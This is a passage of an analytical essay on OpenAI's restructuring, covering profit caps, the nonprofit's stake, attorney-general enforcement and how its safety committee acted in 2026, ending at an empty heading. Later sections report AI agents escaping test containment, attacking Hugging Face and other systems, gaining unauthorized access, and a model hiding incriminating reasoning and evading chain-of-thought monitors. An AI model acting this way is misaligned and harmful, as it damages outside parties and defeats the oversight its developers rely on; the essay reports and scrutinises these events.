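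These terms also complicate the safety committee's power to halt a release. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models, and under the October terms its research rights extended to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The committee oversees the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", which do not include Microsoft. Neither company has publicly explained whether a halt would bind Microsoft, or who decides which guardrails are appropriate. If the committee judged a model too dangerous for OpenAI to sell, the nonprofit would be relying on Microsoft's caution or a judge's reading of a private contract. Microsoft would have its own reasons not to sell the model, and a court might well find that releasing it was inconsistent with appropriate guardrails.

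Microsoft can now also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, it must stay below a limit on computing power, though the limit is far above what companies used to train the leading models of 2025.

Not For Private Gain called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created the for-profit company in 2019 to fund technology that the nonprofit would govern. It also acknowledged that the right would have been hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. Few investors would pay much for shares in a company that might have to hand over its most valuable product once it was finished.

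### How the profit caps worked

If an investor put $1 billion into the company in 2019 with a cap of 100 times the investment, the investor could receive at most $100 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $150 billion, the other $50 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it came to $60 billion, the investor would keep all of it. The nonprofit would therefore gain from the caps only if the company became extraordinarily profitable, but it could then gain a great deal.

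OpenAI expected the second outcome if it succeeded. It wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. In a talk published as STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever said the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid them what it owed. Ordinary shares, by contrast, entitle their owners to part of the profits for as long as the company exists.

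Outsiders could not value the nonprofit's right to profits above the investors' caps because they did not know what the caps were. OpenAI negotiated them with each investor separately. The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round, which did not include Microsoft. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, collected the little that was known about later rounds. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 the press reported that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this increase.

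A cap that rises by 20 percent a year doubles in about four years and grows fifteenfold in 15 years. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps allowed investors to receive about $272 billion in total. If so, 15 years of increases would raise the total to about $4.2 trillion. The table shows roughly what the nonprofit would receive in each case.

| Total paid to all owners | Old terms, caps fixed at $272 billion | Old terms, caps raised to $4.2 trillion | New terms, 26% of the shares |
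|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old terms are better for the nonprofit once the total passes about $370 billion if the caps are fixed, or about $5.7 trillion if they rise. These figures are crude because they leave out the warrant, the nonprofit's own small capped stake, any dilution of its 26 percent, and the claims that OpenAI sold to investors after Levine's estimate. But they show how reasonable estimates of the nonprofit's gain or loss could differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

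### What the shares and the warrant are worth

If 26 percent of the company was worth $130 billion at the closing, the whole company was worth $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price would make it worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares, but it will certainly issue them to investors and staff. If the number of shares grew by 5 percent a year, it would roughly double in 15 years, and a tenfold rise in the share price would then make the company worth about $10 trillion.

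The valuations in news reports exaggerate how far the share price has risen. Investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, two and a half times its value at the closing, but $133 billion of the increase is new cash they put in. Even so, if the nonprofit holds about 22 percent, its stake is worth roughly $276 billion on paper, about 2.1 times its value at the closing.

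The warrant is harder to value. Not For Private Gain described it as paying out if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. On its structure page, OpenAI describes a stricter condition, which counts only the price when the warrant expires after 15 years. Under this condition, if the shares reached twelve times their original price in 2032 but were at eight times in 2040, the nonprofit would get nothing from the warrant.

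OpenAI also says that the nonprofit will receive more shares the further the price exceeds a set level. If that level is ten times the share price when the restructuring closed, the warrant will be worth little when the price is just above that level. If the warrant covered shares worth $50 billion at the closing and the price rose twelvefold, those shares would be worth $600 billion, but the nonprofit would have to pay $500 billion for them, leaving a gain of $100 billion. Its ordinary shares, if it had kept them all, would be worth $1.56 trillion.

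The $50 billion figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Without that number, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit is "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at the closing, so the claim depends on the warrant or on Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the nonprofit's.

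### Whether the exchange was fair

The investment bank Moelis & Company analysed the deal for Delaware, but the state's Department of Justice did not announce a valuation or a conclusion about fairness. The California Attorney General relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable. OpenAI's board, which had independent financial advisers, approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI has not published the advisers' analysis or the profit caps.

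In September 2025, when OpenAI was planning to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion, Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between $500 billion and what the company would be worth if the caps stayed in place. This is a sensible place to start, but it gives the nonprofit the entire gain from removing the caps, which a buyer and seller would normally share.

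The harshest critic was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought one could plausibly argue for more than $500 billion. According to Transformer, he had argued in an earlier post that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with over half the shares. He reasoned that most of OpenAI's potential profit lies in scenarios where it earns far more than the caps allowed investors to keep. That is probably right if the caps were fixed, but he did not discuss their reported annual increases, which could have wiped out much of the nonprofit's claim.

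Mowshowitz was more convincing about the investors who already had caps. OpenAI needed new money, and new investors may have been willing to accept only uncapped shares, but it could have sold them those shares while holding earlier investors to the terms they had agreed to. Instead, the restructuring removed everyone's cap. Microsoft had invested a little over $13 billion by 2024, and its stake was worth about $135 billion at the closing. If its caps averaged less than ten times its investment, as Altman's 2021 remark suggests they might have, that stake was already worth about as much as the most Microsoft could have received under the old terms.

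OpenAI had told California that its recent investments were conditional on a new structure. Mowshowitz answered that people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion were very unlikely to ask for their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. He is surely right about refunds, but those investors could have refused to invest more.

Nobody has identified a payment for the power to manage the company. In 2024 Robert Weissman estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion, The Markup reported, which was about 19 percent of the company's valuation at the time. The same percentage of $500 billion would be roughly $95 billion. The nonprofit kept some control, so a fair price for what it lost would be lower than that. But in May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers described the shares as replacing the nonprofit's "current economic interests", so on their account it received nothing for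 its management power.

The lawyers also made a decent case that the nonprofit would gain. Its old claim on profits might have paid nothing for decades, or ever. Shares would give it "more immediate access to capital", and it could also use the company's technology and staff. The company has been losing billions of dollars a year, and the old claim would pay only if it became one of the most profitable in history. A cautious trustee might well prefer $130 billion of ordinary shares to that claim.

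David Schizer, an expert witness at the Musk trial, thought the nonprofit had been treated unfairly in its transactions with the company and Microsoft. John Coates, testifying for OpenAI, replied that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. The same objection applies to nearly everyone in this dispute, including those who think the deal was fair, because OpenAI has not released the numbers needed for such an analysis.

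If the profit caps were close to fixed, the restructuring left the nonprofit better off in ordinary futures and worse off in extreme ones. That trade is awkward for this charity because OpenAI created the caps when it thought AGI might produce extraordinary wealth, and the charity's mission concerns what happens to humanity in that case.

### Whether the nonprofit's wealth rewards speed

When Taylor (2025) announced the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*, he pledged $25 billion of the nonprofit's money to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", by which he meant protections for people, companies and infrastructure against the risks of AI. The health work will start with open datasets and grants to scientists. Taylor gave no timetable. At the $1 billion a year that the nonprofit initially planned to spend, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil.

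Money for AI resilience could do a lot for safety, but Not For Private Gain describes a conflict of interest. The nonprofit might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models, since the results could cost the company money. It might also favour job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

The larger worry is that the nonprofit's stake could influence the safety committee. If halting a release lowered the share price by 10 percent, the nonprofit would lose $13 billion at the closing valuation, more than half of its pledge. The mission-only rule forbids the committee's members to consider that loss. But Taylor has written that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit will have for its philanthropy, and a director who believes that may find it hard to separate the money from the mission.

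Not For Private Gain's warning that the warrant favours speed is weaker if the payout depends only on the share price in 2040. The directors would then have little reason to expect a three-month delay in 2027 to affect the payout, unless they thought it would make OpenAI lose the race to AGI.

A better objection is that the warrant rewards gambling. Suppose the company could choose between a certain ninefold rise in its share price and an even chance of an eighteenfold rise or total collapse. The nonprofit's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average either way, but the warrant would pay only if the company took the gamble and won.

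The old profit caps also gave the nonprofit a financial incentive to pursue risky growth, probably a stronger one. Its main claim paid out only in very good outcomes, and above the caps it would have received every extra dollar, compared with 26 cents now. On paper, exchanging that claim for ordinary shares reduced the nonprofit's incentive to take risks, though the warrant partly offsets this. Critics who prefer the 2019 structure can't easily argue that it gave the nonprofit less reason to want growth.

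The caps did more to restrain investors and employees. Someone who had reached a cap would have gained nothing from further growth, and so would have had less reason to oppose a halt. Under the new terms, all shareholders gain whenever the share price rises. Shareholders can't order a release, but investors can withhold money and employees can leave, as they threatened to do in 2023. The company has also agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and it will need revenue to pay for them.

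The nonprofit also has a new short-term reason to care about the share price, because it may have to sell shares to fund its grants. If the committee halted an important release a month before a large sale, the nonprofit would have less to give away. It could reduce this risk by selling some shares early and investing the money elsewhere, so that its grants don't depend on OpenAI's next product. Selling enough shares at the closing price to cover its full $25 billion pledge would have cut its stake from 26 to 21 percent. The nonprofit would have given up some votes and possible gains, but its directors could have halted a release without putting the pledge at risk.

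## How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

If the nonprofit's directors approved a dangerous release to protect the share price, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be the most likely to sue them. Both can rely on the terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025 and on much older powers over charities. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, however, it relied on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law.

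### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) negotiated with OpenAI works mostly like a contract. The San Francisco Superior Court decides any disputes about it. The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. A future attorney general could still agree to release OpenAI from it, and members of the public would struggle to object in court because the terms apply only to the parties.

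The parties are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the nonprofit. The company did not sign, although many of the terms are about its conduct. If the company failed to publish its annual report, for instance, Bonta's simplest complaint would be that the nonprofit had not made it do so. This is a little circular, since the terms exist partly because people doubted that the nonprofit could control the company. Renny Hwang signed for the nonprofit as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is part of the business the nonprofit controls.

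The memorandum's wording also leaves room to dispute what California could do about a breach. The terms appear under the heading "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, but the next line is "It is therefore agreed", which suggests promises. A court can order OpenAI to keep a promise, but a false statement would mainly free California from its own promise, which was only not to object to a transaction that has now closed. If the terms were just representations, Bonta might have to challenge the restructuring itself, and few judges would want to take apart a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars. A judge would probably treat most of the terms as promises, because they describe what OpenAI "will" do. But the memorandum contains no penalties, and OpenAI did not agree in advance to an injunction.

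Kathy Jennings's Statement of No Objection rests on eight commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice listed when it announced her decision. They overlap substantially with California's, but the list doesn't mention regular meetings or public reports, or name a court. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings could argue that it had obtained her non-objection with a promise it didn't keep. She could also use her ordinary power to sue the nonprofit's directors. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over disputes.

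### What OpenAI must tell California

| Duty | How often | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee are available to meet the attorney general | Twice a year | The safety committee |
| Senior people from the company are available to meet him | Quarterly, or more often as needed | A right to particular documents |
| The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission | At least once a year | Any required content on safety, or an outside auditor |
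| The nonprofit gives notice of certain major changes | At least 21 days before it consents | A right to refuse |
| The nonprofit gives notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance | A minimum period |

The meetings are probably the most useful item. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with Bonta's office and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission", which is much more than a charity regulator can learn from an annual form. Strangely, though, the directors Bonta is entitled to meet belong to the strategy committee. He could also invite Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and a refusal would look terrible, but the memorandum doesn't oblige Kolter to attend. OpenAI's people also only have to be "available", so if a busy attorney general's office never asked for a meeting, OpenAI could comply without holding one.

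The annual report has to "demonstrate" progress toward the mission, which encourages OpenAI to write promotional material. OpenAI could satisfy the memorandum without mentioning a release that the safety committee delayed, or one that it approved over a member's objection. The requirement still improves on Delaware's PBC statute, under which a company has to report only to its shareholders, and only every two years.

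The nonprofit must also pay for experts the attorney general hires, but only when they review changes that require 21 days' notice. If Bonta wanted a specialist to examine a model's test results, California would have to pay. This seems backwards, because his office has plenty of lawyers who understand changes of control and presumably very few people who can evaluate an AI model.

### Notice before the nonprofit gives up control

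The 21-day rule applies before the nonprofit consents to:

- a change of control of the company;
- any change to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation;
- an amendment to the certificate that removes the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares;
- moving either headquarters out of California.

After the 21 days, the nonprofit can consent to the change even if the attorney general objects. He could then stop the change only by persuading a judge that it was unlawful.

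Notice is still useful to the attorneys general, even without a veto. A notice that omits a material fact does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the three-week period with a vague letter. Three weeks should be enough time to prepare a request for an emergency order. The attorneys general had no veto in 2025 either, and the possibility of a lawsuit was enough to make OpenAI change its plan.

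The rule less clearly covers the most drastic step the nonprofit could take, giving up its Class N shares. The list covers amendments to the certificate, but a shareholder can hand shares back without amending anything. "Change of control" fits better, since nobody would still have the sole power to appoint the board. But the memorandum does not define that phrase, which in corporate contracts often means that a buyer has acquired most of the votes. "Consenting" is also an odd word for something the nonprofit would do itself.

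Bonta would probably win this argument, but one more line in the memorandum could have prevented it. As written, the memorandum leaves any decision to relinquish the shares "in the control of the NFP Board". Delaware's condition is broader. It requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would surely include relinquishing the shares, though Jennings's announcement does not specify how many days' notice.

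Giving up the shares would also end several of California's other protections. The nonprofit keeps its control and approval rights only while it holds the shares. The safety committee's authority doesn't depend on holding them, but it extends to the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates", and the company might no longer be one. Bonta could sue directors who gave the shares away for nothing, because control of the company is arguably the charity's most important asset. He would have a harder case if they sold the shares for a good price and said they would spend the money on AI safety.

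### A dangerous release approved for money

Suppose testers tell the safety committee that a new model can help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. Kolter and Paul Christiano want to wait for better safeguards. The other three members, who also sit on the board of the company, which is about to list its shares, vote to approve the model, and it goes on sale the next morning.

OpenAI would not have to tell either attorney general about a model release. The memorandum doesn't entitle Bonta to the committee's minutes, and his next meeting with executives might be two months away. Unless the model caused visible harm, he would probably depend on Kolter, Christiano or an employee to tell him.

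Some states have tried, not very consistently, to protect employees who speak up. In August 2026, 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that no one suffered for whistleblowing. Alabama, one of the 15, then demanded the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Alabama may only want witnesses, but employees who know that OpenAI would have to compile the list might keep quiet.

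Jennings could sue over the release on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Bonta could sue under the memorandum, California's charity law or both. Kolter and Christiano might also be able to sue, but the other directors could probably remove them first, which might end their right to sue. The nonprofit owns enough shares to sue the company's directors, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

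Everyone else has to ask an attorney general for help. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta during the Musk trial, asking him to evaluate whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments in the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project. He can decline such requests. In 2025, his office refused Musk's invitation to join his lawsuit because Musk had not shown that this would serve the public interest, PYMNTS reported in *California Declines to Back Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

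Whoever sued would have a difficult case to prove. Delaware's courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the corporation, and they defer to a charity's directors in much the same way. A judge would not overrule the release just because it seemed foolish. The attorney general would have to show that the three members were pursuing something other than the mission, or that a personal interest had affected their votes. An email with the words "we can't slip before the listing" would help a great deal. But the members might well have cited the need to stay at the frontier, whether or not that was their real reason.

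It might be easier to challenge how the committee reached its decision. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's directors are in a better position because the company has a safety committee, but their position would be weaker if the committee had repeatedly ignored its own testers' warnings.

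The memorandum somewhat helps California in this case because the nonprofit agreed in it that its directors "shall" support the mission and act with loyalty and care. A breach of those duties is therefore arguably a breach of the agreement, and Bonta could take it to the San Francisco court without first arguing about whether California may police a Delaware board. He would still have to meet Delaware's standard, which the memorandum adopts. The terms about the safety committee would be less useful, because they give the committee the power to halt a release but don't say when it must do so. They would be much more useful if the company had launched the model without asking the committee.

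If the attorney general won, a judge could order OpenAI to suspend the model until directors without a conflict of interest had reconsidered it, and in a serious case might remove the directors responsible. The judge would be very reluctant to decide whether the model was safe. The order would probably come after the launch, but OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, so a late order would still help protect hospitals that had not yet been attacked.

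### The older powers over charities

California's attorney general could already supervise OpenAI's nonprofit before the memorandum. The state's main charity statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, lets him investigate charities and sue them. In an emergency these powers are stronger than the memorandum, because he can subpoena documents without waiting for the next quarterly meeting. He reserved all his rights when he signed the memorandum, so he can use his statutory powers as well as its terms.

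The memorandum may be most valuable for settling who is subject to the statute. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers carefully left open how far California's authority extended. Five months later, the nonprofit signed the memorandum, which states that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California" and names it as an example of an out-of-state charity that the statute covers. The nonprofit would now have trouble arguing otherwise in court.

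But the nonprofit's directors no longer manage the company, so an attorney general who used charity law to challenge a decision by its executives would have to show that those directors should have used one of their remaining powers to stop it. Obsolete reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was less worried about the overlap between the two boards because the attorneys general can still enforce the directors' duty to the mission. He has a point, but the company's directors also have a duty to shareholders, which gives them more ways to defend a bad decision.

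### The investigations before the lawsuit

Other states acted before California sued, using consumer-protection law. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI days after it filed for a stock market listing. That month the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the nonprofit and the company under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

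In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack, mainly against the AI platform Hugging Face, which prompted new inquiries. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 14 other attorneys general in writing to Sam Altman. They argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the testing that had led to the attack until it could show that it could test safely.

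That demand covered only evaluations that prompt models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to The Next Web, not all of OpenAI's research. A letter also can't compel anyone to stop. Florida went further and asked a court for a temporary injunction against work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its subpoena, part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws.

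Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and announced a subpoena of his own on 1 October. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was by then running an industry-wide inquiry. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to giving Bonta information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

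### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company on 16 November in the San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He says it deliberately removes or omits protections when training and experimenting with models, although it had assured the public that these tests were strictly controlled. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

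The complaint also alleges attacks on code repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and another incident in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and this figure attracted the most attention. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that these were cases OpenAI had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They could conceivably range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to one breaking into a database. Bonta's public statement called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging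 Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), which makes it sound as if the other 79 were similar attacks.

Bonta says he can't tell how serious the other incidents were because OpenAI has "stonewalled" him. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI can point out that it supplied the figure of 80 itself, and that he sued less than seven weeks after announcing his October subpoena, a short time for a large company to produce documents. It has less of an excuse for withholding a detailed list, since it must have counted the incidents to reach a total. If the allegation is true, Bonta did not get the facts he most needed through the quarterly meetings and "timely information" in the memorandum.

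Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to IBTimes UK, it covers OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value. California courts accepted a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But lead paint was in a great many homes, while the incidents Bonta describes affected particular organisations, so he will probably have to rely heavily on what the agents might do next.

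Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, the surrender of its profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation per misled customer, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The injunctions matter more for safety, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors models during testing, and could hold it in contempt if it disobeyed.

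Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta. Other labs have had similar incidents, and Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) mentions Anthropic and Meta. Those incidents are a reason to investigate the other labs too, but they do little to show that OpenAI's own testing was safe.

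The lawsuit partly answers the worry that California would go easy on a company it wants to keep. Bonta sued even though the state was benefiting from AI investment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Altman had written in October 2025 that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if sued, although Obsolete noted that executives had reportedly been discussing exactly that.

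### Why Bonta used consumer law

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Bonta did not bring a separate claim for breach of the memorandum or of the directors' charitable duties. The complaint's opening paragraphs treat the nonprofit and the company as a single "OpenAI" and do not mention the mission, the memorandum or the safety committee. Charity law could still be relevant, because a claim over unlawful business practices can rest on the violation of another statute.

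The choice makes sense because it makes the case easier to win. Bonta does not have to prove what any director was thinking, and he can sue the company directly for what its staff did. The memorandum would also have been harder to apply, because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, where the safety committee's powers are open to dispute.

The choice is less encouraging for anyone who hoped California would restrain OpenAI mainly through the 2025 terms. Bonta could have brought nearly the same case against a company that had never had a nonprofit. He also sued the nonprofit rather than treating it as a check on the company, and he is asking for penalties that would come out of the charitable assets his office is responsible for protecting. He may have had a practical reason to sue it, since an injunction against the body that appoints the company's directors could be useful, and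 Florida had named both defendants in June. His choice doesn't mean he thinks the nonprofit's directors did their duty, as he may be waiting for documents before he accuses them of anything.

Delaware may be the better place for that accusation, because its law governs the nonprofit's directors and its attorney general represents the people they serve. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, two weeks before California sued. A subpoena demands information and does not mean she has found a violation. But if the documents show that the nonprofit's directors knew the tests were dangerous and did nothing, she could bring the charity-law case that Bonta has not brought.

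## How the safety powers were used in the first year

Delaware's attorney general may learn from her subpoena what the nonprofit's directors knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Outsiders have only OpenAI's announcements, a few interviews and some sworn testimony, and the announcements rarely distinguish the company's managers from the nonprofit's directors.

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one major model and held back another. If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered any of this, its powers work in practice, but if managers made the decisions and told the committee afterwards, the decisions are evidence only that OpenAI's managers were sometimes cautious.

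According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the chief executive or someone designated in his place makes the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press that its concerns went well beyond existential risks to "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's main decisions about dangerous models in 2026 fell well within that description.

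Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, which is the best evidence that it has acted. The committee has existed in its current form since September 2024, so either delay may have come before the restructuring. A request is also weaker than an order, and if the company agreed to wait, the delays don't show what would have happened if it had refused.

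### The response to the Hugging Face attack

On 5 July, after agents had knocked out one of OpenAI's internal systems, the company's staff opened a security incident, repaired the system and made the important safety decision to resume cybersecurity tests. Within days, agents from those tests were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages in late May. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand how significant the May activity was. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI conceded "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

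If those leaders did not understand the danger, the committee probably didn't either, and it could not use its right to halt things over a problem it hadn't heard about. But the committee also oversees the company's safety processes, so it could have insisted on a rule that any agent reaching the internet without permission be reported to someone senior. Nothing public shows whether it had ever looked at how such warnings were passed on within the company.

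OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack. In that announcement and its updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee had oversight of the company's review and that OpenAI was briefing it regularly on new infrastructure controls, which were slowing down research. OpenAI also said it would go through the results with the committee and the company's Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. A spokesperson repeated the point about oversight to Fortune (2026) three days later.

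OpenAI did not say that the committee required or approved any of the controls. Telling a committee about controls already in force is different from asking its permission. In overseeing the review, the committee could have done more than receive briefings, such as choosing the investigators or questioning staff. OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and with METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks and published their own findings. If the committee selected these groups or set their terms, it made real use of its authority, but OpenAI described the arrangements as its own.

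OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. It listed responses that included locking away the model mainly responsible, delaying training runs and speeding up work on alignment, but did not attribute any of them to the committee. By September, OpenAI had replaced the sentence about the committee's oversight at the top of its July page with a link to the findings. That is an ordinary edit when a review ends, but readers still did not learn what the committee had concluded. Judging from the record, managers probably acted and kept the committee informed. The committee may well have agreed with them, though OpenAI did not say so in these statements.

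OpenAI wrote that it never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so the committee's right to halt a release would not have helped.

By early October, OpenAI had fired members of its safety staff who had worked on the investigation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the firings, but a committee that oversaw the investigation ought to ask why people who worked on it lost their jobs, especially since the committee depends on such people for information.

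### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand its monitoring and raise its alignment standards. The pause lasted longer for some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

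OpenAI wrote all of this using "we" and named no committee or board. It did not say who set the new requirements or who decided that the training run met them.

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, though the information they reached there was publicly available. This time it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The promise did not specify whose confidence was required, and it did not give the committee a say, although the committee arguably has a claim to one over training.

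### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing after deciding that Astra might reach this level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company announced on 1 September that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later. It gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking capabilities.

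OpenAI had some good evidence for its decision. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack, which gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in on 56 percent of its attempts at the test, and Astra never did.

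OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to clarify how the test based on the attack related to the model's training. It added that observing no failures did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

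A careful committee would have asked about both problems before the release, and this one may have. Under the memorandum, the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and releasing the first Critical model seems a very clear example of such an action. OpenAI named neither the committee nor the nonprofit in its announcement of 1 September or its safety overview. Either the committee approved the release and OpenAI did not mention it, or the unpublished contract allows a release without the committee's approval.

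The committee can require safeguards like the limit on hacking capabilities. But managers had their own reason to impose this one, because the Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, requires stronger protections for a Critical model.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

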